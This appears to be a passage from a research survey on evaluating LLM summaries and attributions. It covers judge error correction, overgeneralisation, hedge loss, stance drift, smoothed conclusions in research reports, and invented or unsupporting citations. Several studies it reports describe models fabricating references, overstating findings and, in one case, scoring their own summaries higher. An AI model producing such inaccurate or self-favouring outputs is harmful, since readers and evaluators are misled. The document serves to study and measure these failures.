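An LLM judge misses some unfaithful summaries and flags some faithful ones, and both mistakes distort the published rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of unfaithful summaries that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of faithful summaries that it passes. Researchers can estimate both by having people label a sample. The rate the judge reports is then:

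observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 15% of summaries. The true rate of unfaithful summaries is (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.70, or about 7%. Out of 1,000 summaries, about 71 are unfaithful, and the judge flags 57 of them along with 93 of the 929 faithful ones. The observed rate is about twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged summaries are faithful.

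Such errors can also hide differences between models. If the same judge flags 12% of another model's summaries, the gap between the two models looks small. After correction, their rates are about 3% and 7%, so one model is unfaithful more than twice as often as the other.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates it uses. If people labelled 100 summaries as faithful and the judge passed 90 of them, its specificity could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. In the example, the true rate of unfaithful summaries could then be between zero and about 12%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly. When unfaithful summaries are rare, most of the labelling effort should therefore go into measuring how often the judge flags faithful ones.

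The human labels may be wrong too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* warns against treating a benchmark's labels as indisputable and recommends having people adjudicate disagreements. Otherwise, a real error that the judge flags but the annotators missed will count as a false alarm.

A judge may also treat some models' summaries differently from others', which a single correction for all models would miss. Liu and colleagues used all five models as judges but excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries. When they included those verdicts, the human lead over Claude Opus 4.6 in faithfulness shrank from 0.49 points to 0.26. For one judge out of five to move the average that far, Claude must have scored its own summaries more than a point higher than the other judges did.

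The same figures partly support one of the eight errors in the abstracts. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that self-judging mainly inflates scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues count this as a reversal because they conclude that the bias shows mainly in coherence and conciseness, where it changed which side came out ahead. But in their results, self-judging reduced the human lead most for faithfulness, by an average of 0.14 points, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the other three qualities. Gemini misreported the researchers' conclusion, but its claim about faithfulness fits their data, so a judge that checked only the data might have missed the misattribution.

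### What LLM judges verify

Judges also behave differently when they have information beyond the source text. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges detect that an answer relies on an outdated document. They used internet standards because the publisher records which standard replaces which. Each judge received an answer citing a replaced standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. In some runs it also received a line from a register of replacements. For 24 of the 48 standards, the researchers deleted the replacement from the register, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

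The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Register lists "in force" | Same line, marked as an unverified note | Same line, with a warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With the incomplete register, every judge missed errors that it had caught from the texts alone, and in most of these cases it raised no objection. Changing "in force" to the literally true "no replacement recorded" helped little. When the register was complete, the judges caught nearly everything, but a simple lookup would have done the same.

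A judge checking reports of people's positions could fail in the same way. Suppose it has both of Maria Lindqvist's interviews and a database that still lists her 2024 support for the car charge as current. It may rely on the database and accept the outdated claim. The experiment involved technical standards, so this is only an analogy, but it is a good reason to label such a database as incomplete or leave it out.

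The results also show that sensitivity depends on the set-up as much as on the judge. GPT-5.5 caught 96% of these errors from the texts and 38% with the incomplete register. Using the 96% figure to correct the error rate measured by a system with an incomplete register would badly underestimate the true rate.

Shah and colleagues counted a judge as catching an error only if it gave the right reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of 48 correct answers that cited the new standard, but never because it thought the standard was out of date. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 46% if every objection counts and zero if only relevant ones do. A judge of summaries should likewise have to name the unsupported claim, because a verdict of "unfaithful" may be based on a complaint about style or length.

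### Fully supported and still misleading

Consider another summary of Adeyemi's piece:

> Tom Adeyemi has sold shoes in the old town for 22 years. He expects the planned charge on cars to lose him a third of his customers, most of whom drive in from the villages. The villages get two buses a day.

Every claim has support, so this summary scores 100%, compared with 83% for the first. But a reader would think Adeyemi opposes any charge, when he has offered to back one on lorries and to accept one on cars if the buses improve. The score is the share of the summary's claims that are supported, so it doesn't measure what the summary leaves out. Vectara's leaderboard has the same limitation, since a model could do well by restating a safe sentence or two. Google DeepMind's first stage guards against answers that ignore the request, though a clear but incomplete summary like this one might still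 pass.

To measure coverage, a checker reverses the test by listing the source's main points and asking whether the summary entails each one. Adeyemi's piece has four: the charge would cost him a third of his customers, the air is bad, he would back a charge on lorries, and he would accept one on cars after the villages get a half-hourly bus. The first summary covers three, or 75%, and the second covers one, or 25%. Question-answering checks can also be reversed, with questions drawn from the source and answered from the summary.

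The result depends on which points are listed, so two people should write the list independently before they see any summary. They should also mark the points that no summary may omit. Both summaries leave out the conditions under which Adeyemi would accept a charge on cars. These are arguably the most important part of his position, but averaging over four equally weighted points makes the omission look minor.

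Dropping only the condition is a different fault. The summary then claims "Adeyemi would accept a charge on cars", which a careful entailment test should reject, because accepting a charge on certain terms doesn't entail accepting it without them. But the test can go wrong when the program splits a summary into claims. Suppose a correct summary reads, "He would accept a charge on cars if the villages first got a bus every half hour." If the program splits off "He would accept a charge on cars", it will either flag a correct summary or pass a claim that Adeyemi never made. Conditions, and hedges such as "I think", have to stay attached to their claims.

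Emphasis is harder to score. A summary could include all four points but spend three quarters of its length on lost customers, which take up about a quarter of the piece. Applying the representation ratio to points instead of speakers gives about 3, which is high enough that someone should check the summary. But length is an imperfect guide to importance, because an author may use most of a column for background and state the actual position in one line.

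Raters find omissions as well as unsupported claims in models' summaries. Liu and colleagues found that humans outscored models by about as much on informativeness, the closest of their four ratings to coverage, as on faithfulness. The headache specialists also deducted fewer points for missing important concepts from their colleagues' answers than from any model's.

A more direct test is to ask readers what they think the author believes. One group reads the full piece and another reads only the summary. Both are asked whether Adeyemi would accept a charge on cars, and can answer "yes", "no", "only on certain terms" or "impossible to tell". Readers of the full piece should choose "only on certain terms". If most readers of the summary choose "no", the summary has misrepresented him, even if its faithfulness score is high.

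## Changes in strength, scope and stance

A summary can keep a person's topic, and even most of their words, but change the strength, scope or direction of their view. Dropping "I think" from Maria Lindqvist's "I think a charge on cars in the old town would clean up the air" makes her claim stronger, and dropping "in the old town" makes it broader. A careful entailment test should catch both changes, but they are small, and readers often disagree about them. Researchers have developed separate measures for strength, scope and *stance* (whether someone is for or against something).

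### Coding the scope of a claim

*Overgeneralisation* means restating a limited claim as a broader one. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries for it, written by ten models that have all since been replaced. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading medical and science journals, often several times under different conditions, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

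Two coders classified each text's conclusions as restricted or generalised. A text counted as generalised if any of its claims about results had one of three features.

One feature is a *generic*, a statement about a whole category that gives no quantity. "Parental warmth is protective" is a generic because it doesn't specify whether the claim covers all parents, most or only some. Another feature is the present tense. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, which describes the people in one trial. ChatGPT's summary, that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, describes coffee drinkers in general. The last feature is a recommendation. One group of researchers wrote that their results supported using the Mediterranean diet for certain patients, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered"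 for them.

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and agreed well with the others (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). Agreement is easier here than in most studies of meaning because the features are largely grammatical. But grammar is only a rough guide to how a summary changes someone's position. For example, the diet researchers had come close to a recommendation themselves, so Claude's change was slight. The coding can also miss overgeneralisation. If only the women in a trial improved, summarising the result as "patients in the trial improved" broadens the claim, but the coding misses this because the sentence is still in the past tense and about a particular group.

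Other cases are clear. Researchers had concluded that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and it added a claim about safety that was not in the researchers' conclusion.

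### What Peters and Chin-Yee found

The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves did. The accuracy request was an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not try it with every model.

| Model | Plain request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
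| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Models seldom narrowed a conclusion. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of 3. The Claude models stayed closest to the originals, and their differences from the abstracts were not statistically significant.

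Asking for accuracy made every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet do worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people who try not to think of something think of it more, but they did not test that explanation. They also tried only one wording, which warned against inaccuracy in general and did not mention scope.

The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for doctors. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek produced 600 summaries of the same 100 articles. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations than the human ones, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

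"Five times" is easy to misread because it refers to odds, not shares. If 30% of the human summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, which is a little over twice the share and still a large difference. Journal Watch writers are experts writing for other experts, and the models might have done better in a comparison with press officers or reporters. The comparison with Journal Watch also left out Claude, the most faithful model family in the rest of the study.

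Nobody appears to have repeated this study on models from 2026. The closest work from that year measures loss of certainty in rewritten sentences and overstated conclusions in long research reports.

### Losing the hedges

*Hedges* are words such as "may", "suggests" and "possibly" that show how sure a writer is. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. They asked models to paraphrase them, to rewrite the findings as news, or to simplify the radiology sentences for patients.

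GPT-5.4-mini scores each rewrite by comparing it with the original, without being told which is which, and judging which text states the main finding with more certainty. It can rate either text as clearly or slightly more certain, or report no clear difference. It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, and the pair counts as a tie if the two verdicts favor different texts. The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which the rewrite is judged more or less certain than the original.

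The five main models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of sentences when paraphrasing scientific findings. The rates were 44% to 75% in news rewriting and 12.5% to 38% in the two medical tasks. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

Larger models did not reliably do better, and some tended to understate certainty rather than overstate it. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, lowering certainty in 31% and raising it in 15.1%, so it was about twice as likely to make a scientist's findings sound too uncertain as too certain.

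Much of this measured change is uncertain. When 129 people judged 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters. The judge model matched the average human verdict better than a typical individual did, but an average of people who disagree is a weak standard. The rates also count differences rated "slight", many of which another reader would not notice.

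The direction of the changes is stronger evidence than their total. Random errors by a judge that isn't told which text is the original should produce about as many rises as falls. Such errors can't explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 raised certainty about twice as often as it lowered it in the radiology sentences. Belem and colleagues also checked whether the judge was reacting to shorter sentences, and found that length did not fully account for the results.

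The same judge found a change of certainty in 23.9% of news sentences that journalists had written about the same scientific findings, well below the models' rates. However, the journalists were not following the same instructions and may have had other information about the research.

Repeated rewriting can raise certainty further. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. Models altered the certainty of a smaller share of claims when they worked on whole documents. In academic abstracts, they altered 15% to 25% of claims, and raised certainty at least three times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues have not yet validated their document-level scoring against human judgements.

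Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the average distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. With these instructions, increases and decreases in strength roughly balanced, so a tester who looked only at the average shift would find almost none, even though about 40% of the rewrites still had the wrong strength.

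Findings conflict on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and recommended low settings. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at 0. The first study measured scope in summaries and the second measured certainty in single sentences, so both results may be right, but a low temperature is not a dependable remedy.

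### Overstated conclusions in research reports

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett tested newer systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the cited evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole supports only a weaker or narrower one. One report said that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem in training models on scattered data, when the cited research showed only that it reduced the problem.

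Their program extracts a report's main conclusions and searches the cited documents twice for each, once for supporting evidence and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. It groups the evidence by topic so that a judge model can compare evidence on the same topic. The judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), and a score of 3 or more counts as material.

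Across four sets of questions, the share of conclusions with material smoothing was 23% to 32% for the two GPT-5.6 systems, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Questions that asked which of two approaches was more promising tended to lead to smoothing, because the systems dropped qualifications to justify a choice.

The judge is far from exact here too. Two people who scored the same 73 conclusions gave identical scores 58% of the time, and one of them confirmed 62% of the conclusions that the judge flagged as material. At that rate, if the judge flagged 29% of a system's conclusions, a person would also flag about 18% of all its conclusions, plus any that the judge missed.

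Smoothing occurs partly because the systems open few of the pages they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and relied almost entirely on short search extracts for the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues gave the two models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions with material smoothing.

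| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

Specific instructions therefore worked where Peters and Chin-Yee's general warning had failed, though the two studies used different models and tasks. The reports covered whole fields of research, so the rates do not show how often a system overstates one person's view. But a report would overstate a scientist's view in the same way if it said she had "resolved" something she had only improved.

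### Scoring a change of stance

A summary can also make an author seem closer to the other side of an argument. *P^3SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) includes an early attempt to measure this. It uses a classifier, a program trained to label text as left, centre or right in American politics, and gives these labels the values −1, 0 and 1. The success rate is the share of summaries with the same label as their article. The stance distance is the average gap between the two values, where a left article with a centre summary has a gap of 1.

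Liu, Feng and colleagues used the classifier to label 500 news articles and summaries of them by six systems, including the first ChatGPT. More than half of the summaries had a different label from the article. They then built P3Sum, which repeatedly checks a summary with the classifier while writing it and steers it back towards the article's label. P3Sum had success rates of 54% to 55% on three collections of news, compared with 49% to 54% for the best older system on each. But the same classifier both steered and graded the summaries, so some of the gain may come from fitting the classifier rather than preserving the author's view.

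The headline figure is also doubtful, because summaries written by people did no better. By the same measure, 57% of the human summaries in one collection and 61% in another, XSum, changed the article's stance. In XSum, 38% supposedly moved all the way from left to right. XSum consists of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and many of the articles are not about politics. A classifier based on American political news probably labels short British sentences badly, since BBC writers are unlikely to have reversed the politics of more than a third of their own articles.

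Such errors can make faithful summaries appear to change stance. Suppose every summary preserves the stance perfectly, and the classifier labels any text correctly 80% of the time, with its mistakes split equally between the other two labels. If its errors on the article and the summary are independent, the labels match when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong in the same way (2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02). The other 34% of summaries appear to change stance. At 70% accuracy, the figure is about 47%, close to what Liu, Feng and colleagues reported for the systems they tested.

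The classifier's errors on an article and its summary probably aren't independent, which would lower these figures. But a short summary gives the classifier less text to work with, which would raise them. Liu, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier makes mistakes but don't report its accuracy on summaries, so nobody can subtract the effect of those mistakes from their result. A future study could estimate that effect by running the classifier on summaries that several readers had already judged to preserve the author's stance, and counting how often it still reported a change.

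In one example from Liu, Feng and colleagues, the system T5 summarised an article from late 2020 which predicted that Joe Biden would face limits from a Republican Senate, a conservative Supreme Court and hostile Trump supporters. The summary repeated this prediction, and the classifier labelled the summary left and the article centre. They criticise T5 for the incorrect claim about the Senate, which the Democrats went on to control, but T5 reported the article's claim faithfully. Its fault was leaving out the article's analysis of how different groups had voted.

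Left, centre and right are also too coarse for most questions about a person's position. Tom Adeyemi, the shopkeeper, opposes the car charge as planned, supports a charge on lorries and would accept one on cars once bus services improve. A useful classifier would label his stance on each proposal as for, against, conditional or unclear, and then do the same for the summary.

### Stance changes in edited writing

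*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied writing assistance using 86 student essays from 2021 that argued for or against self-driving cars. Three models revised the essays in light of an expert's comments, sometimes with instructions to correct only the grammar.

One student wrote that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit deleted "perhaps" and added that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". It also reversed the student's reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The expert's comments may have prompted some of these changes, but none of them corrected grammar.

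Abdulhai and colleagues also measured how far each revision moved an essay on a numerical map of meaning. The models moved essays further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. An essay's position on the map depends on style as well as content, so the distances don't show how many students ended up with a different opinion.

In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among those who relied on it heavily. But the participants chose how much to use it, so people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

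These changes affect attribution because the edited text becomes part of the author's record. A later summary may report that text accurately and still misstate what the author meant. Readers are unlikely to suspect that the meaning has changed. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers trained in computing or statistics could not reliably tell which research abstracts a model had written or edited, and they rated the edited ones most favourably. The study did not check whether the edits were accurate.

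### Reporting beliefs that are false

A model's own information can also interfere with its report of what someone else thinks. The standard test for this is the KaBLE benchmark. Zou and colleagues' results come from KaBLE, as does Nguyen and Salim's question "Do I believe that X?" The task with that question uses 500 true claims and 500 false ones, and another task asks about a third person instead of the user.

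*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, found that models confirmed 54.4% of false beliefs in the first person and 80.7% in the third. The 2025 version added newer models, which showed almost none of the weakness in the third person but were only slightly better than the older models in the first. According to Nature Asia, the older models were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one.

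The third-person result is reassuring for attributions to other people, but it comes from single sentences that state the belief outright. The losses were larger in Zahraei and colleagues' tests with longer documents. The first-person weakness matters when users ask an assistant to summarise their own notes or emails, because the assistant is then reporting the user's views.

Nguyen and Salim (August 2026) found that the size of the first-person weakness depends on the verb. They tested 18 ways of expressing a belief on ten open-weight models and measured how much more accurate the models were on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 28 percentage points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt", it was −14, because models were less willing to confirm a user's doubt when the doubted claim was true.

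The result for "vaguely remember" may overstate the problem. In ordinary usage, people can only remember that something happened if it did, so "no" is a defensible answer when the claim is false. This reasoning doesn't apply to "I am certain", since people are often certain of false things.

Stated confidence had a similar effect. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate when users said they were 0% to 80% confident. When users said they were 100% confident of a false claim, accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model. If the pattern also holds in the third person, models would be most likely to misreport the false beliefs that people hold most firmly. Nguyen and Salim tested only first-person statements and no leading commercial models, so this is still unknown.

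### Which causes have been tested

Fact-checking is the best-supported cause of the errors on false beliefs. When a model's written reasoning checked whether the claim was true, the model answered correctly for 25.1% of false claims, compared with 75.8% when it did not check. Nguyen and Salim's instruction not to fact-check also raised accuracy for every kind of verb, including "vaguely remember" and "seriously doubt", so the difference probably isn't just due to which questions led to checking.

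A further intervention inside the models reduced the weight that each gave to the disputed claim while answering. This raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% in Llama 3.1 8B, but had little or no consistent effect in the other nine. The experiments show what the models do wrong when they answer, but not which part of training causes the error.

A model's opinion of a claim does not seem to explain the loss of hedges. Belem and colleagues asked models whether they supported each scientific finding and found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1) between the answers and the changes in certainty. This need not conflict with the results of Zahraei and colleagues, whose documents contradicted things that models confidently treat as settled, while models may have no firm view of a new research finding.

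Explanations based on training remain largely untested. In an interview published by Utrecht University as *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models pick up broad claims from their training texts, because human experts overgeneralise too. Peters points out that many of the original articles contained no such claims, but their summaries did. The models can't have simply copied these claims from the articles, but they could still have learned to overgeneralise from other texts.

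How models interpret generics may also play a part. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found that laypeople, scientists and models understand sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently, and that models associate generic wording with wider scope and stronger evidence. A model that summarises another model's summary might therefore take a generic to claim more than the original research supports. It is unknown whether this way of interpreting generics also leads models to write them.

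The other main possible cause is the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Raters may prefer answers that sound confident and widely applicable, which would teach the model to drop qualifications. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which this training made models favour expressions of certainty when answering questions, but none of these studies tested its effect on summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview version, overgeneralised less than most other new models, but one model is weak evidence. A better test would be to have one model summarise the same texts before and after this training and compare how many hedges and limits the summaries keep.

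## Citations: whether the source backs the attribution

Assistants often cite a source when they report someone's position, and readers tend to treat the citation as proof. Suppose an assistant writes that Maria Lindqvist would vote for a charge on cars in the old town, which she expects to raise 2 million a year, and cites the *Harbour Gazette* of March 2024. A reader checking the citation has to find out whether the article exists, whether it includes her promise to vote for a charge, and whether it supports the whole sentence. In this fictional example, the article exists and includes the promise, but she made it conditional on the night buses and said nothing about revenue.

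### Existence, content and full support

A program tests whether a source exists by looking up the citation's title, authors, date and publication in databases. It usually accepts near matches to allow for typing errors, and a person then searches by hand for whatever it could not find. To test whether the source contains the claim, a checker has to open it and find a passage in which the person named in the attribution makes the point. Checking for full support requires testing whether the source entails each individual claim, as when checking a summary.

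The rates for these tests have different denominators, so they can't be added together. Suppose an assistant gives 100 citations, and 10 of the sources don't exist. Of the 90 that do, 18 (20%) don't contain the claim. Of the other 72, 24 (33%) support only part of it. Adding the percentages gives 63%, but only 52 citations failed. The correct total of 52% is still a poor guide to what needs fixing, because a database search can catch an invented source but not a missing condition.

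Rates from separate studies are even harder to combine. Studies of invented references mostly ask models to cite from memory, while studies of whether sources support the claims often give models the documents.

### References that do not exist

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and extracted 331,809 from the answers. They classed 50.29% as invalid because a program found no work with a sufficiently similar title. They checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

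The models' rates ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.8%, GPT-5 at 50.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.5%. Several were small models that few people would choose for research, so the overall figure doesn't describe a typical assistant. The models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

The prompt also made fabrication likely. It demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and forbade an empty list, so a model that could produce only six real references still had to list at least ten. Turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect, and GPT-5's fabrication rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. But Xu and colleagues accessed the models through an outside service, and its web search setting may not have activated the companies' own search tools.

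The test compared only titles, so it counted a real paper as valid even when it was credited to the wrong researcher.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, also compared authors and years. Across ten models and 69,557 references, the share without a match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini gave only about half as many references as most of the others, which may partly explain its low rate. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for classics. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern, where 28% of references dated 2000 and 99% of those dated 2025 were invalid. If this holds for interviews and speeches, a model citing from memory will be least reliable about what someone said most recently, which is usually the best evidence of their current position.

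Invented references are far rarer in published work. Xu and colleagues also checked 2.2 million references in papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security, and confirmed 739 as invalid, about one in 3,000. These appeared in 1.07% of the papers. The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. In biomedicine, the 2026 audit of about 2.5 million papers, reported by CIDRAP, found that one in 277 papers (0.36%) contained an invented reference in early 2026.

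The conference figures include human errors, such as a wrong title that appeared in 16 papers, probably because a website's "cite" button supplied it. The gap between 50% of generated references and one in 3,000 published ones is unsurprising, since most authors don't ask a model for 30 references and publish them unchecked.

### Real sources that do not back the claim

In law, models more often cite a real source that doesn't support the claim than one that doesn't exist. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) examined 15 models' answers to 350 questions, written without web access, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The answers contained 5,140 citations of numbered legal norms, such as articles of a statute. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a norm that does not exist. Checking only whether the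 cited norm exists would therefore catch about one in 29 of the bad citations.

GPT-5.4, since overtaken by newer models, cited the right norm 90.3% of the time, while Nvidia's Nemotron 49B did so 23.1% of the time. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, but a legal expert and two students checked the norms in a sample of answers. They agreed with the judge in 91% of cases and found no false alarms.

The results probably differ from Xu and colleagues' largely because of how laws and papers are labelled. A statute may have hundreds of consecutively numbered articles, so a wrong guess usually matches a real article, whereas a guessed title seldom matches a real paper. Citations for opinions can resemble either. "In a 2023 interview with the BBC" will often match some real interview with a well-known politician, but an invented headline will probably match nothing.

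The models were especially bad at identifying who had decided a case. They averaged 0.24 out of 1 on these questions, the lowest score for any kind of short-answer question, compared with 0.51 on questions about the difference between two legal concepts. A model may therefore explain a legal idea fairly well and still credit it to the wrong judge.

People also cite real sources for things those sources don't support. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes a check of 15 quantitative claims in a first draft against the works it cited. Five failed. The source contradicted one, and the other four were broader than the evidence. Two versions of the text also credited the same headline figure to different parts of an experiment. Gozel had read the papers and was under no deadline. Five failures in 15 are compatible with a true error rate from about 15%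 to 58%, so this result doesn't conflict with the estimate that about one in six medical quotations is wrong.

### Exact quotes that support part of a claim

Putting an exact quote next to each claim should let readers check the support quickly. *Verifiable by Construction*, published in September 2026, tested how well this works with 14 models and 222 questions about preventing and treating heart disease and diabetes. Each model received relevant sections of four clinical guidelines and had to follow every claim with a quote. A judge model was given only the question, the claim and its quotes, and classified the quotes as supporting all of the claim, part of it or none.

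The table gives results for seven of the models, as percentages of each model's claims. For the last column, the judge also searched the guideline sections for support missing from the quotes.

| Model | Exact quote attached | Quotes support the whole claim | Whole claim supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
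| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted almost perfectly, but its quotes fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. Nearly all the other claims had partial support. Of the 401 claims with an exact quote but not full support, 347 added a detail missing from the quote. For example, one claim advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quote did not include a starting week. Another 40 claims overstated the strength of a recommendation, and 9 widened its scope.

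Most of the missing details were in the guidelines, as the 85.1% in the last column shows. The 37.1% therefore measures how often a reader could verify a claim from the quote alone, and does not show that Claude made up the other 62.9%. Claude wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, but it also did worse on sentences of similar length. Telling the models that their quotes must support every point of a claim helped most of them but did not close the gap.

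Two people labelled 70 cases, and their labels agreed well with the judge's (kappa 0.86 and 0.81). Another judge model, Grok 4.3, agreed less closely with the original judge (0.65), so small differences between models' scores mean little.

An attribution with the same fault might state that Lindqvist wants a charge on cars to protect children's health, and then quote her exact words about cleaner air. The quote is genuine and relevant, but she never mentioned children. A reader who sees the quote may well assume it supports the whole sentence.

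### Why opinions may be different

These results may not carry over to reports of people's opinions. Guidelines and statutes are official texts divided into numbered sections, and the clinical test gave models relevant sections for questions the guidelines could answer. A person's views may be scattered over years of interviews, some behind paywalls, and may contradict each other, which should make errors more common. But a report of an opinion also tends to contain fewer doses and article numbers, where one wrong digit makes a citation fail.

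Changes of strength may also make up a larger share of the errors when the source is a person's opinion. They were far less common than missing details in the clinical test, but guidelines state how strongly they recommend something, while people rely on hedges, which models often drop. None of these studies tested citations for people's opinions, so their percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for such citations.

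### Retrieval and reference checkers

Retrieval makes models less likely to invent sources, because they can cite the documents they find, but it does less to ensure that those documents support the claim. Magesh and colleagues, cited by Manrique and colleagues, found that commercial legal research tools answered incorrectly 17% to 33% of the time despite using retrieval. The research agents that Singha Roy and colleagues tested opened only a small share of the pages they cited, so they could easily miss a qualification.

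Asking several models is a useful way to check whether a cited work exists. When three or more of the models Naser tested named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. Agreement between models is weaker evidence about what a work says. On Manrique and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

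Authors and publishers can also run automatic reference checkers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested several on a mix of real and false references. The table shows the share of false references each checker caught and the share of real ones it wrongly flagged. The last column is calculated from these rates, assuming that 2% of all references are false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication.

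| Checker | False references caught | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
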